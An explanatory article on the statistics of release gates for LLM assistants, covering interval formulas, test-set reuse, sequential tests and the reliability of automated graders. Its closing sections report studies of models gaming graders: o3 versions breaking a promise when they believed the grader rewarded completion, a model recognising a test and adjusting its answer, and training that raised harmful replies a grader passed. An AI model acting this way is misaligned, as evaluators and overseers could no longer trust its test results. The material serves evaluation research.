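The choice of interval formula matters most for the small test sets that companies tend to have. The textbook formula is *s* ± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the score and *n* is the number of test cases. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this formula for test sets of fewer than a few hundred cases. If a candidate passes 200 cases out of 200, the formula gives a zero-width interval at 100%, even though the true pass rate could be lower. The Wilson interval, which Bhardwaj uses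 by default, runs from about 98% to 100%. In the 2025 paper's comparison, Bayesian intervals and better-suited classical ones did well, while bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also performed poorly.

### When no case fails

If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly ln(20)/*n*, and ln(20) is about 3.

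If none of the bank's 400 privacy cases produces a leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as 0.75%. If only 100 of those cases are hostile, the leak rate for hostile requests could be as high as 3%. A team that wants to claim fewer than one leak in 1,000 hostile requests needs to test about 3,000 of them without a leak.

One agent that De Jesus describes drafts updates for investment clients, and its gate requires 100% compliance with a list of prohibited phrases. Its hand-written test set contains ten briefs, seven of which push the agent toward breaking a rule. An agent that handled all seven correctly could still fail on 35% of such briefs. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the approximation 3/*n* is too high for so few trials.) De Jesus expects the set to grow as reviewers add failures from production.

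Running the same 100 adversarial test cases five times each doesn't replace adding 400 new ones, because the repeats add no information about how the model handles requests outside the test set.

### The price of a guarantee

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, asked how large a test set must be for a gate's verdicts to deserve a stated level of trust. They built what they believe is the first continuous integration system for machine learning. A team writes its release condition in the configuration file, and the system calculates the number of test cases. The main lines of one example are:

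```
condition  : n - o > 0.02 +/- 0.01
reliability: 0.9999
adaptivity : full
steps      : 32
```

Here *n* is the accuracy of the new model and *o* is the accuracy of the old one. The condition requires the new model to be at least two percentage points more accurate, with an estimation error of no more than one point. The answer must be right with probability 0.9999. "Full" adaptivity means that developers see each verdict immediately. The team expects to use the test set 32 times.

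A further setting determines what happens when the error range includes the threshold. The "fp-free" (free of false positives) mode rejects the model, so the measured gain in this example must exceed three points for the model to pass. The "fn-free" (free of false negatives) mode accepts it. A safety gate would normally use "fp-free", which resembles failing closed rather than failing open.

To calculate the number of cases, the system starts from Hoeffding's inequality. This limits the chance that the average of *N* independent scores between 0 and 1 misses the true average by more than ε, whatever the distribution of the scores. If δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer, the required number is

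*N* = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For an accuracy estimate within one percentage point (ε = 0.01) at a reliability of 0.9999 (δ = 0.0001), this gives about 46,000 labels, meaning test cases for which someone has supplied the correct answer. Halving ε quadruples the number of labels, while cutting δ from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it.

### Why each verdict uses up the test set

The figure of 46,000 covers a single test. If the team tests 32 models and the developers never learn the results, the figure rises to about 63,000, because each test needs a smaller δ to keep the total risk the same.

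Reusing a test set does much more harm if developers see the verdicts. If a prompt fails by one case, the developer may change a few words and try again until a version passes. That version may be better, or its wording may merely suit those particular cases. Because the earlier verdicts influenced the later prompts, the test set is no longer independent of the prompts it is supposed to measure.

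Renggli and colleagues handle this by counting possible histories. Assume that the developer's next model depends only on the starting point and the verdicts so far. After one verdict, the developer can go in two directions, after two verdicts in four, and after *H* verdicts in 2^*H*. If the test set is large enough to give the right answer for every model on every branch, it gives the right answer on the branch that the developer actually follows. The formula then uses δ/2^*H* in place of δ:

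*N* = (*H* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

With 32 tests and a one-point error, a reused test set needs 156,955 labels. Each verdict shown to a developer adds about 3,500. The total is still far below the roughly two million labels needed for a fresh test set for every model. If the team accepts an error of five points, the initial 156,955 drops to 6,279.

Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical because two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label. That pace is plausible for sorting pictures. If checking an assistant's reply against the bank's rules takes a minute, four people can check fewer than 2,000 a day, and even the five-point version would take them more than three days.

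### How ease.ml/ci reduces the cost

The system can reduce the number of labels needed by sending verdicts to someone outside the development team, which brings the requirement back to 63,000. A middle option lets developers see each verdict until the first pass, after which the team must supply a new test set. This also requires about 63,000 labels, because every earlier verdict was a fail and so only one history is possible at each step.

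The larger saving comes from the overlap between the old and new models. The accuracy difference *n* − *o* depends only on cases where one model is right and the other is wrong. The system therefore has a third variable, *d*, the share of cases where the two models give different answers, which it can measure without labels.

For one test of *n* − *o* with a one-point error and a reliability of 0.9999, the basic method must estimate each accuracy to within half a point, which takes about 198,000 labels. If the models differ on at most 10% of cases, the difference has a small variance, and Bennett's inequality, which is related to Hoeffding's but uses the variance, reduces the requirement to about 19,000 cases. People have to label only the cases on which the models disagree, or about 1,900. This matches the savings of up to two orders of magnitude that Renggli and colleagues report, with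 about 2,000 labels for a typical test.

Only part of this saving applies to chatbots. A classifier that sorts loan applications gives one of a few answers, so two versions often agree exactly. Two versions of an assistant rarely give identical replies, and the bank has to grade both to know whether they differ meaningfully. The bank still needs fewer cases because of the lower variance, but it must grade all of them.

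When a test set has reached its planned number of uses, the system prompts for a new one. Developers can then use the old cases freely for practice. This is the easiest part of the design for a company to copy, because it requires only a counter.

### How much reuse hurts in practice

The history-counting argument covers even a developer who fully exploits every verdict. Ordinary developers seem to overfit less. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents develop machine-learning models for eight tasks while repeatedly querying the same validation set. Scores on that set stayed close to scores on hidden data throughout. In another experiment, agents that learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. A gate that hides exact scores may therefore hinder developers very little.

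The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the hidden one. A company that lets a prompt-writing agent read its gate's test cases should expect similar overfitting. The reassuring results also came from validation sets of at least 5,000 examples, so they are less reassuring for a team with 400.

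Reporting separate results for each category of case makes reusing a test set riskier. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied test sets that score models on several criteria. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set size needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is on the order of that logarithm, the required size grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

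Allouah and Duchi also attacked four public LLM benchmarks. The attack generated thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined the rules that received favourable feedback. When the feedback included scores by task, the combined system ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials. With only an overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. No development team submits 32,768 random candidates to its own gate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary work. Companies should set a minimum score for each customer group, but showing developers all of those scores could make the problem worse. A company can use every group score in the verdict and show developers only some of them.

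A stricter remedy is to demand more evidence as the test set is reused. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate called REUSE for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. The gate returns only the promotion decision, and it divides one error budget among all the decision histories that could have led to the current test. Because most proposals fail, it counts histories by the number of promotions, which gives far fewer than the 2^*H* possible sequences of *H* decisions when promotions are rare. REUSE guarantees with a probability of, say, 95% that every change promoted during the whole run is a real improvement.

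The required evidence still rises steeply. In one example, each round tests one candidate, the total error budget is 5%, and half of each share goes to the promotion test. In the first round, a candidate that breaks nothing needs to fix at least 8 cases that the current version gets wrong. In round 32, after five promotions, such a candidate needs to fix at least 39.

In the experiment testing REUSE, a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest cover, over 200 rounds with up to eight proposals each. Up to 20.7% of promotions were false with rival gates, and none were with REUSE. The final program's accuracy under REUSE was within 0.04 percentage points of the best rival's. The reused test sets had 2,000 or 10,000 cases. With only a few hundred, a gate this strict might reject nearly every proposal.

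### A simulated gate with known answers

Researchers can seldom measure how often a real gate is wrong, because nobody knows the candidates' true quality. In a simulation they can set that quality, as Zeloni and colleagues did for the statistical part of their consulting firm's gate.

The gate replaces each pass rate with a range of plausible values. If *k* of *n* cases in a category pass, it represents the true rate by a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*. This is the standard Bayesian result for someone who started out considering every rate equally likely. The gate draws random values from these distributions for the baseline and the candidate, weights the categories, and counts how often the candidate comes out more than three percentage points worse. That share is the estimated probability of a meaningful regression. At 80% or more the gate blocks the candidate,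 and at 40% or more it sends the candidate to a reviewer. (A more lenient profile starts reviews at 50%.)

The simulation tested candidates that were five points worse than the baseline in every category, equally good, or five points better. The number of cases ranged from 20 to 200, with 1,000 repetitions for each combination. For comparison, a naive gate promoted any candidate whose observed score was no more than three points below the baseline's. In the table, "held back" means that the gate either blocked the candidate or sent it to review.

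| Cases | Worse candidate promoted: naive | Worse candidate promoted: AGO | Equal candidate held back: naive | Equal candidate held back: AGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 40.3% | 48.6% |
| 30 | 37.4% | 35.1% | 43.7% | 47.3% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 39.3% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 23.4% | 30.0% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 17.9% | 23.8% |

The AGO gate promoted 22.2% to 35.1% of the candidates that were worse than the baseline, compared with 29.3% to 41.8% for the naive gate. But it also held back four to eight percentage points more of the candidates that were as good as the baseline. It blocked only 3% to 10% of these outright and left the rest to reviewers, who had to spend more time on them.

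The two changes are about the same size, which suggests that the AGO gate is mainly stricter rather than better at telling good candidates from bad. The lenient profile supports this reading, since its false pass rate ranged from 29.8% to 43.9%, no better than the naive gate's. With no prior information, the estimated probability of a regression exceeds 50% at about the point where the observed drop exceeds three points, so the lenient profile applies nearly the same rule as the naive gate. A team could get much of the benefit of the strict profile by tightening the naive gate's margin. The estimated probability is still useful for separating clear regressions from doubtful ones.

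Even with 200 cases, both gates passed between a fifth and a third of candidates that were five points worse. A team would need about 1,800 cases to bring the naive gate's false passes down to 5%. The simulation assumes that the verdict on each case is correct, which LLM graders cannot guarantee.

### Comparing versions case by case

Zeloni and colleagues treat the baseline's and candidate's results as independent, even when both versions answer the same questions. This wastes information, because both versions tend to fail hard questions, and comparing them case by case cancels out that shared difficulty. Zeloni and colleagues defend the simplification as cautious because it pushes doubtful candidates towards review. But it also overstates the uncertainty about a clearly worse candidate, so the gate may send it to review instead of blocking it.

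*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses paired results to gate the edits that agents make to their own instructions. For each edit, the gate counts wins (cases that only the new version solves) and regressions (cases that only the old version solves). It ignores cases where both versions succeed or both fail. If the edit made no difference, each remaining case would be equally likely to be a win or a regression. Five wins and three regressions could easily be luck, since an edit that made no difference would produce five or more wins in eight such cases 36% of the time. It would produce eight wins and no regressions only 0.4% of the time.

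The gate can also count a regression as worse than a missed improvement. If a regression weighs twice as much as a win, the new version must win significantly more than two thirds of the disagreements. A separate limit caps the share of previously solved cases that the new version may break.

Wang and colleagues compared this paired gate with a simpler one that accepted any increase in the average score, using four language models and five sets of tasks. On a set of office questions, edits accepted by the simpler gate broke 42.8% of the cases that one model had previously solved, while edits accepted by the paired gate broke none. The paired gate had fewer regressions in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task set, and the highest final score in all 20. Some of the apparent regressions were probably variation between runs.

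### Many turns from few users

Nearly all of these calculations assume that cases are independent, and live traffic violates that assumption. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) tested the assumption on their own business-analysis assistant, using 8,537 conversation turns from 1,136 users. They randomly split the users into two halves and used the gate to check whether the assistant performed worse in one half than in the other. Both halves had used the same assistant, so any alarm was false. They repeated the split 4,000 times.

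When the gate treated every turn as an independent observation, it raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. Checking seven measures at once explains part of this, since seven such checks would produce at least one false alarm about 28% of the time even if the turns were independent and the measures unrelated. Most of the rest occurs because the same person asks similar questions repeatedly and meets the same problems, so a few heavy users can shift a rate for the half they land in.

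Ren and Ahn then changed the test to treat users as the independent units, and used half the splits to set a threshold for each measure. On the other half, the seven measures together raised a false alarm 4.5% of the time, just under the 5% target. But all the splits draw on the same 1,136 people, so the thresholds might not hold as well for new users.

They also measured what the corrected gate could detect. They planted defects in one half of the logs, for instance by blanking out answers, and increased the number until the gate noticed in 80% of runs. It could detect these changes:

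| Planted defect | Smallest change detected in 80% of runs |
|---|---|
| File-summary template used by mistake | 1.5 points |
| Unprompted disclosure of the operating company | 2.1 points |
| Failed answers | 3.2 points |
| Users repeating a request | 18.1 points |
| Users repeating a request after a failure | 35.5 points |
| Slower answers | 46% longer |

Answers normally failed on 3.6% of turns, so the failure rate had to nearly double before the gate could reliably detect a change. Ren and Ahn conclude that the gate catches only large regressions at the assistant's current traffic. Any company with logs can run both experiments before it relies on a gate, and neither requires a faulty release.

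Offline test sets have the same weakness when many cases come from one situation. If a program writes 20 wordings of each of 20 situations, the test set has 400 cases, but an assistant that misunderstands one situation may fail all 20 of its wordings. An interval calculated as if the 400 cases were independent will then be too narrow. As with users, the remedy is to treat the situation as the unit.

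### Checking after every observation

Testing is slow and costs money, so teams like to check early results and stop once the answer seems clear. This makes an ordinary significance test unreliable, because its 5% error rate applies to one look at a fixed number of cases, and every extra look adds another chance of a false positive. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), which describes a system for improving robot control software, measured the effect in simulation. With a look after every 100 trials, up to 1,200, an ordinary paired test promoted candidates that were no better 16.1% of the time, about three times its nominal rate.

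*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a test that remains valid however often anyone checks the results. The gate starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and runs the old and new versions on the same cases. Whenever exactly one succeeds, it bets half its current wealth on the new version. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss halves it. If the new version is no better, the bet is fair at best, and by Ville's inequality the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The gate accepts the new version when its wealth reaches 20, so the false-acceptance rate is at most 5%, even if someone checks after every case.

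Eight straight wins are enough to reach 20. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins. If the cases run out first, the gate rejects the candidate.

ZayxShawn compared PACE with greedy acceptance, which keeps any change that raises the score, on small language models that revised their own prompts. The reused test set had 40 questions, and 120 separate questions served as a check. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. Greedy acceptance made three or more changes per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no gain on the separate questions. PACE made only the real improvement, with about 18% fewer evaluations. In another experiment, the models' answers varied at random and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance still made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE made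 fewer than one change per run on average.

These results are stronger evidence against greedy acceptance than for PACE. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of cases did about as well as PACE in both experiments, which had only three to five runs per setting. PACE's advantage is that nobody has to choose the number of cases in advance.

The 5% limit also applies to each candidate separately, so if a team submits 100 useless candidates, the gate may accept about five. Sun and colleagues add that PACE doesn't account for how later candidates adapt to earlier results on the same test set. ZayxShawn treats this as a question for experiments.

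PACE also misses small improvements. If each bet is half the wealth, the wealth grows in the long run only when the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. A version that wins 55% of them will therefore usually fail, however many cases the team adds. Smaller bets would let the gate accept smaller improvements, but it would take longer to accept large ones. In an experiment with a milder harmful instruction, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18.

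A test that demands proof of improvement doesn't suit the bank's friendlier prompt, and neither do MLflow's settings. *RAGWarrant* (2026), a design for document-search assistants, instead requires proof that the candidate stays within a non-regression margin, meaning that the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in quality must be above that limit. The candidate must also be shown to be cheaper or faster, a condition the bank could replace with its own reason for the change. If the interval crosses the limit, the result is inconclusive and the candidate does not advance.

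Such proof requires more cases than most teams have. Suppose two versions each pass 86.5% of cases, the average in Zeloni and colleagues' simulation, and the largest acceptable loss is three percentage points. If the versions disagree on 10% of cases, the bank needs about 690 cases for an 80% chance of promoting the equally good candidate at 95% confidence. With its 400 cases, the chance is about 60%. If the bank tested the two versions on separate sets of cases, it would lose the benefit of pairing and need about 1,600 cases for each.

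## Automated graders and missing evidence

The calculations so far assume the verdict on each test case is correct. When the output is free text, that verdict usually comes from a grader, and a larger test set does not correct the grader's mistakes.

### How a grader reaches a verdict

The gate sends an LLM the customer's question, the candidate's answer, any documents the answer should rest on, and a rubric. Maiorano's published rubric has three criteria: the answer addresses the question, invents nothing, and stays within safe limits (for instance, it doesn't leak personal data or follow injected instructions). The LLM replies in a fixed, machine-readable format with a 0 or 1 for each criterion, an overall verdict, and a one-sentence reason. An answer passes only if it meets all three criteria.

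Other graders return a number. In the gate that Zeloni and colleagues built, the grader gives each answer scores between 0 and 1, including one for adherence, which is how well the retrieved documents support the answer. A score of 0.8 or more passes. This cut-off applies to a single answer, unlike a floor, which applies to the share of answers that pass.

Grading errors distort the measured share of bad answers predictably. Suppose a grader catches 70% of bad answers and wrongly fails 10% of good ones. A baseline with 5% bad answers will seem to have 13%, and a candidate with 10% will seem to have 16%. The baseline will therefore appear to miss a 95% floor for good answers, scoring 87%, when it actually meets it. The candidate would pass a non-regression margin of three points because it appears only three points worse than the baseline, although it is five points worse. In general, the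 measured difference is the true difference multiplied by a factor equal to the grader's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate, which is 0.6 here.

### The grader study on RAGBench

Two measures of grader quality recur in this literature. AUROC is the probability that a grader scores a randomly chosen good answer above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each label.

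Zeloni and colleagues tested two graders on the same 1,200 answers from RAGBench, a public collection of answers from document-search systems. They used 100 answers from each of 12 datasets. Each answer has a label stating whether the documents support it. The labels come from LLMs calibrated against human annotators, so they contain some errors. OpenAI's cheap gpt-4.1-nano had an AUROC of 0.603, and the stronger gpt-4o had 0.783.

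The weak grader's replies were always well formed and its explanations were plausible, so a team that watched only for errors would not have noticed a problem. Changing the cut-off didn't help, because the grader's scores for supported and unsupported answers overlapped heavily.

The stronger grader's AUROC ranged from 0.620 on legal contracts to 0.883 on questions written by experts. On the DelucionQA dataset, it ranked answers well (AUROC 0.800), but its verdicts at the 0.8 cut-off had a correlation of only 0.17 with the labels. A different cut-off might fix that, but it would help much less on the legal contracts, where the grader ranked answers poorly.

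The proposed remedy is to validate the grader again for every client. Two people independently label a local sample that includes borderline cases, with at least 30% of the labels in the rarer class. Thirty cases are enough for a rough check, but a grader that will influence releases needs 100 or more. The team then measures the grader's agreement with the labels, with confidence intervals, and compares it with the agreement between the two people. Until the results are good enough, the grader can send a candidate to review but can't block it.

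Even 100 labeled replies give only a rough estimate of how often a grader misses unsafe replies, which are the errors that matter most. If 30 of the 100 are unsafe and the grader catches 27, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 97%.

The validation applies to one model, one rubric and one cut-off, and must be repeated if any of them changes. Repeating it costs little because the human labels remain valid. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used Jev, a commercial grader that returns only probabilities. When its supplier released a new version, they rescored all 4,324 of their labelled items for 14 cents. The two versions agreed on at least 98% of items in every dataset.

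Replacing the grader entirely can change the scores much more. *SpatialChain* (2026), a test of reasoning about images, measures how often a model reaches the right answer through reasoning that doesn't support it. When GPT-5.6 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader, one model's rate rose from 22% to 47%, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same. A company that changes graders therefore has to regrade the baseline and reset its floors.

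### Newer graders

Both graders in the RAGBench study are old models, and recent ones do better on factual questions. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) reports that an internal review found GPT-5.2's grading 99% accurate. In *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with human reference labels on 89.9% of 278 rubric decisions.

Results on safety are more mixed. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports kappas of 0.71 to 0.74 between graders and people on whether an output was unsafe, and the graders agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. That comparison used 80 examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 200 replies without seeing the automated verdicts. GPT-4o-mini matched 93% of their labels and the much newer Claude Sonnet 5 only 82%, so a newer model is not necessarily a better grader. Almost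 all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were of the dangerous kind, since 13 of the 100 replies it had passed were unsafe and only one of the 100 it had flagged was safe.

Automated graders are less consistent on financial advice, the bank's main concern. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six graders answer six yes-or-no questions about each reply. The graders largely agreed about replies to violent or criminal requests. On regulated advice and automated decisions, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most replies unsafe, on the grounds that an LLM should not give such advice at all, while the other graders mostly did not. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which grader was right. The six models are also small or fairly old.

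Raw agreement is a poor measure of a grader's reliability. When Cohere's Command A graded advice replies and their translations, its safety verdicts matched 98.7% of the time, but chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09. The grader gave nearly every reply the same verdict, so its verdicts would almost always have matched whatever the replies contained.

A bank would naturally write its own rubric that allows general explanations of a fund but forbids recommendations. Automated graders may not follow this rubric. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 graders, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, safety policies that differed from the usual ones. One policy declared every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. On a multilingual set of requests, the new policies should have changed over 15% of the verdicts,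 but the graders changed about 5%. When measured against the researchers' standard policy, the graders were just as accurate without a policy in the prompt as with the standard one.

The graders could apply the policies. When Alloula and colleagues removed the word "safety" and asked for "category 1" or "category 2", with the same definitions, the graders changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most graders could also apply an absurd policy that prohibited only ball sports. They have difficulty when a policy contradicts what they learned about safety in training, as it would if the bank used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade permitted explanations of funds. The bank can test whether its rubric affects the verdicts by grading its labelled sample twice, once with the rubric and once without.

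Graders tend to miss the same harmful replies, which limits how much a second grader helps. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 replies that people had labelled harmful. Llama-Guard-3, an open grader, missed 15 of those 30, but would have missed only about three if the two graders' errors were independent. In a separate audit of 200 replies, Lee and colleagues found ten harmful ones that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine.

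Those ten replies were also borderline for the two human annotators, who never both called any one of them harmful. The annotators' kappa over the whole audit was only 0.21. Some of the apparent grader error is therefore disagreement about the rule, and the company has to settle that disagreement before it can measure any grader against the rule.

### Checklists and overall scores

Ren and Ahn compared two ways of grading their business-analysis assistant's answers. In the first, the grader gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. In the second, the grader answered separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer reached a conclusion or contradicted itself, and ordinary code calculated the score. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each graded the same 259 answers.

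Checklist scores were more consistent than overall scores. Differences between the answers, rather than between the graders, accounted for 86% of the variation in checklist scores and 81% in overall scores. The gap was wider for whole conversations. When code derived the outcome (such as smooth or blocked) from yes-or-no observations, the two graders' results agreed with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.63 when the graders chose the outcome directly.

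Part of this advantage may come from selection, since Ren and Ahn removed questions on which the two graders disagreed too often. One was whether the answer followed the user's constraints. Another was whether the agent had claimed too much, which Opus flagged in 53 cases and Sonnet in 15. Setting such questions aside until someone rewrites them is sensible for a quality score, but a safety gate still has to check for overclaiming, so a person has to answer that question in the meantime. The two graders also come from one company, and agreement between them doesn't show that either is correct, as Ren and Ahn acknowledge.

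The checklist is also useful in a gate because it lets a developer see which question failed. An overall score of 3 out of 5 could mean that the answer rambled or that it leaked an account balance.

### What the grader gets to read

Ren and Ahn's most useful finding came from checking the graders' input. To save money, their pipeline had sent only the beginning and end of long answers. For the assistant's long reports, the graders had received a median of about 6% of the text. When the graders read 20 of these reports in full, the average score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the share judged free of internal contradictions fell from 90% to 5% (one report). No person checked the contradictions the graders reported, so the true share may be higher than 5%. The earlier 90% was meaningless because the graders couldn't find contradictions between passages they never received.

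Other teams have had similar faults. Before their final runs, Zeloni and colleagues found a bug that limited how many documents reached the grader. In *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), which tests agents that use risky add-ons, one grader was an agent with access to evidence files. When run on Gemini 3 Flash, it often returned a verdict without opening the files, and it agreed much better with the reference grader when it opened them. A gate can guard against these faults by recording how much of each answer it sent to the grader and which files the grader opened, and by treating any verdict based on partial evidence as missing.

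The documents can also be incomplete by design. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) applied a standard measure of faithfulness to 20 answers. The measure flagged at least one unsupported claim in every answer, including five that the researcher judged clean. It counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim, so a bank using it would penalise its assistant for saying that it lacked information.

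### Maiorano's calibration study

Maiorano checked the marketing assistant's gate against other judges on 60 test cases, 20 that the gate had failed and 40 that it had passed. Two people and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each answer without access to the gate's verdict.

| Pair | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Grader and gate | 63.3% | 0.132 |
| First person and gate | 66.7% | 0.167 |
| Second person and gate | 63.3% | 0.000 |
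| First and second person | 83.3% | 0.359 |
| Grader and first person | 80.0% | 0.444 |
| Grader and second person | 73.3% | 0.149 |

Maiorano argues that the low kappa between the grader and the gate is expected because they measure different things. The gate failed 16 answers for slowness and four for routing or measurement errors, none of which is visible in the text. The grader accepted 13 of these 20 answers, and this explanation accounts for those 13 disagreements.

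It works less well for the other nine disagreements, in which the gate passed an answer and the grader rejected it. The grader's reasons included truncated replies, invented product features and the wrong language. The gate is supposed to check for such faults too, since its measure of task success requires a substantive answer without them. Yet none of the gate's 20 rejections concerned what an answer said, whereas the grader rejected 16 of the 60 on content alone. If the grader was right, the gate was missing bad answers.

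The human verdicts don't settle whether the grader was right. The percentages and kappas together imply that the first person rejected 12 answers and the second rejected six, with only four rejected by both. The first person agreed with eight of the grader's 16 rejections and the second agreed with three. Everyone in these comparisons was judging the content of the answers, so slowness and routing can't explain why they disagreed. The two people needed a clearer rule and more practice applying it before their labels could validate either the grader or the gate.

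### Missing results

Suppose the bank runs 400 test cases with a floor of 95%. The assistant finishes 380 of them and passes 362, and the other 20 time out. If the script divides by the finished cases, the score is 95.3% and the candidate passes. If it divides by all 400, the score is 90.5%. If all 400 had finished, the score would have been between 90.5% and 95.5%. Under a rule that allows no leaks, the bank can't confirm a pass if even one case is missing.

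The missing cases are also unlikely to be typical. A hostile request that makes an agent loop is more likely to time out than a question about opening hours. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of spreadsheet work, excludes attempts that end in an error or exceed 60 minutes. That is defensible when comparing what models can do, but in a safety gate it would improve a candidate's result if the candidate hung on cases it would otherwise fail.

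A timeout counts as a failure if the candidate model took too long to respond, because a customer would have been left waiting too. A timeout in the grader provides no evidence about the candidate, so the gate should retry the grading and, if the retry also times out, record the case as not evaluable.

Automated graders can also refuse to score a reply. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a study of a Brazilian Portuguese model, used Claude as its grader, and Claude declined to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the answer said. The average was correct for the remaining four, but the original report did not show that two were missing. In Lee and colleagues' audit, Claude Opus 5.5 gave no verdict on 8 of the 200 replies. Graders are most likely to refuse when the material is dangerous, so refusals remove the evidence a safety gate most needs.

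Careless code can treat missing evidence as a pass. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) examined tools that use LLMs to look for security flaws. One tool treats any reply that does not begin with "TRUE" as safe, so a refusal counts as a clean result. Another converts an unreadable reply into an empty list of flaws. The paper traces the remedy to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 computer security principle that access should require explicit permission, because a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to let people in unnoticed.

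The bank's release rule in Rego promotes a candidate only if every required result is present. The test program in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) likewise passes generated code only if a success signal appears after the tests finish, and it counts a normal exit without the signal as a failure. The researchers tested it with programs that returned nothing, exited cleanly or forged the signal, and it rejected them all. A company can test its own gate similarly by submitting a candidate that gives empty replies or by stopping the grader halfway through a run.

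Zeloni and colleagues apply the principle to malformed scores with a gate that fails the affected measure and sends the case to a reviewer instead of converting the score to a valid number. Replacing the score with zero would make the error look like a terrible answer, and trimming a score of 7 to the maximum of 1 would turn the error into a confident pass.

### What a pass means

Even if all the verdicts are present and accurate, they show only how the candidate behaved under test. If a supplier trained its model on a public test suite, or a developer tuned a prompt on the bank's private one, good results on those cases are weak evidence of how the candidate will handle other requests.

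Training a model against the grader can also lead it to produce more harmful replies that the grader passes. Lee and colleagues trained a small Llama model to avoid harmful replies, with Jev as the judge. When the reward was a plain pass or fail, the share of replies that Jev confidently passed but a second grader called harmful rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in another. But the success rate of attacks on a standard safety benchmark fell from 29% to about 17%, so the benchmark alone would have suggested a clear improvement. When the reward was Jev's probability, harmful replies that Jev confidently passed became a smaller share of all replies to harmful requests in all 11 runs, but a larger share of the remaining harmful replies in most of them. The second grader probably overstated the harm, since people agreed with only a small part of what it flagged in other runs.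 A company that fine-tunes a model or optimises a prompt automatically should still keep the gate's grader out of that process and use a different one for development.

A model can also learn to try to satisfy graders in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety evaluator Apollo Research, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run. The researchers trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise.

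A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the models that companies rent. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that seeks the grader's approval can get the same scores as one that shares its developers' aims. If the bank's assistant avoids recommending funds because it expects a grader to penalize it, passing the gate doesn't show how it will behave when it expects no grader.

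A related worry is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an example, GPT-5.5 treats their set-up as a test and chooses its answer accordingly. Agents seem to voice such suspicions rarely in ordinary business tasks. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests enterprise agents, searched 13,326 runs for statements by the agent that it suspected a test. The grader found none, and a keyword search found one, in which the agent had called some table rows "sample/test data". This is only partly reassuring, because a model can act on a suspicion without stating it.

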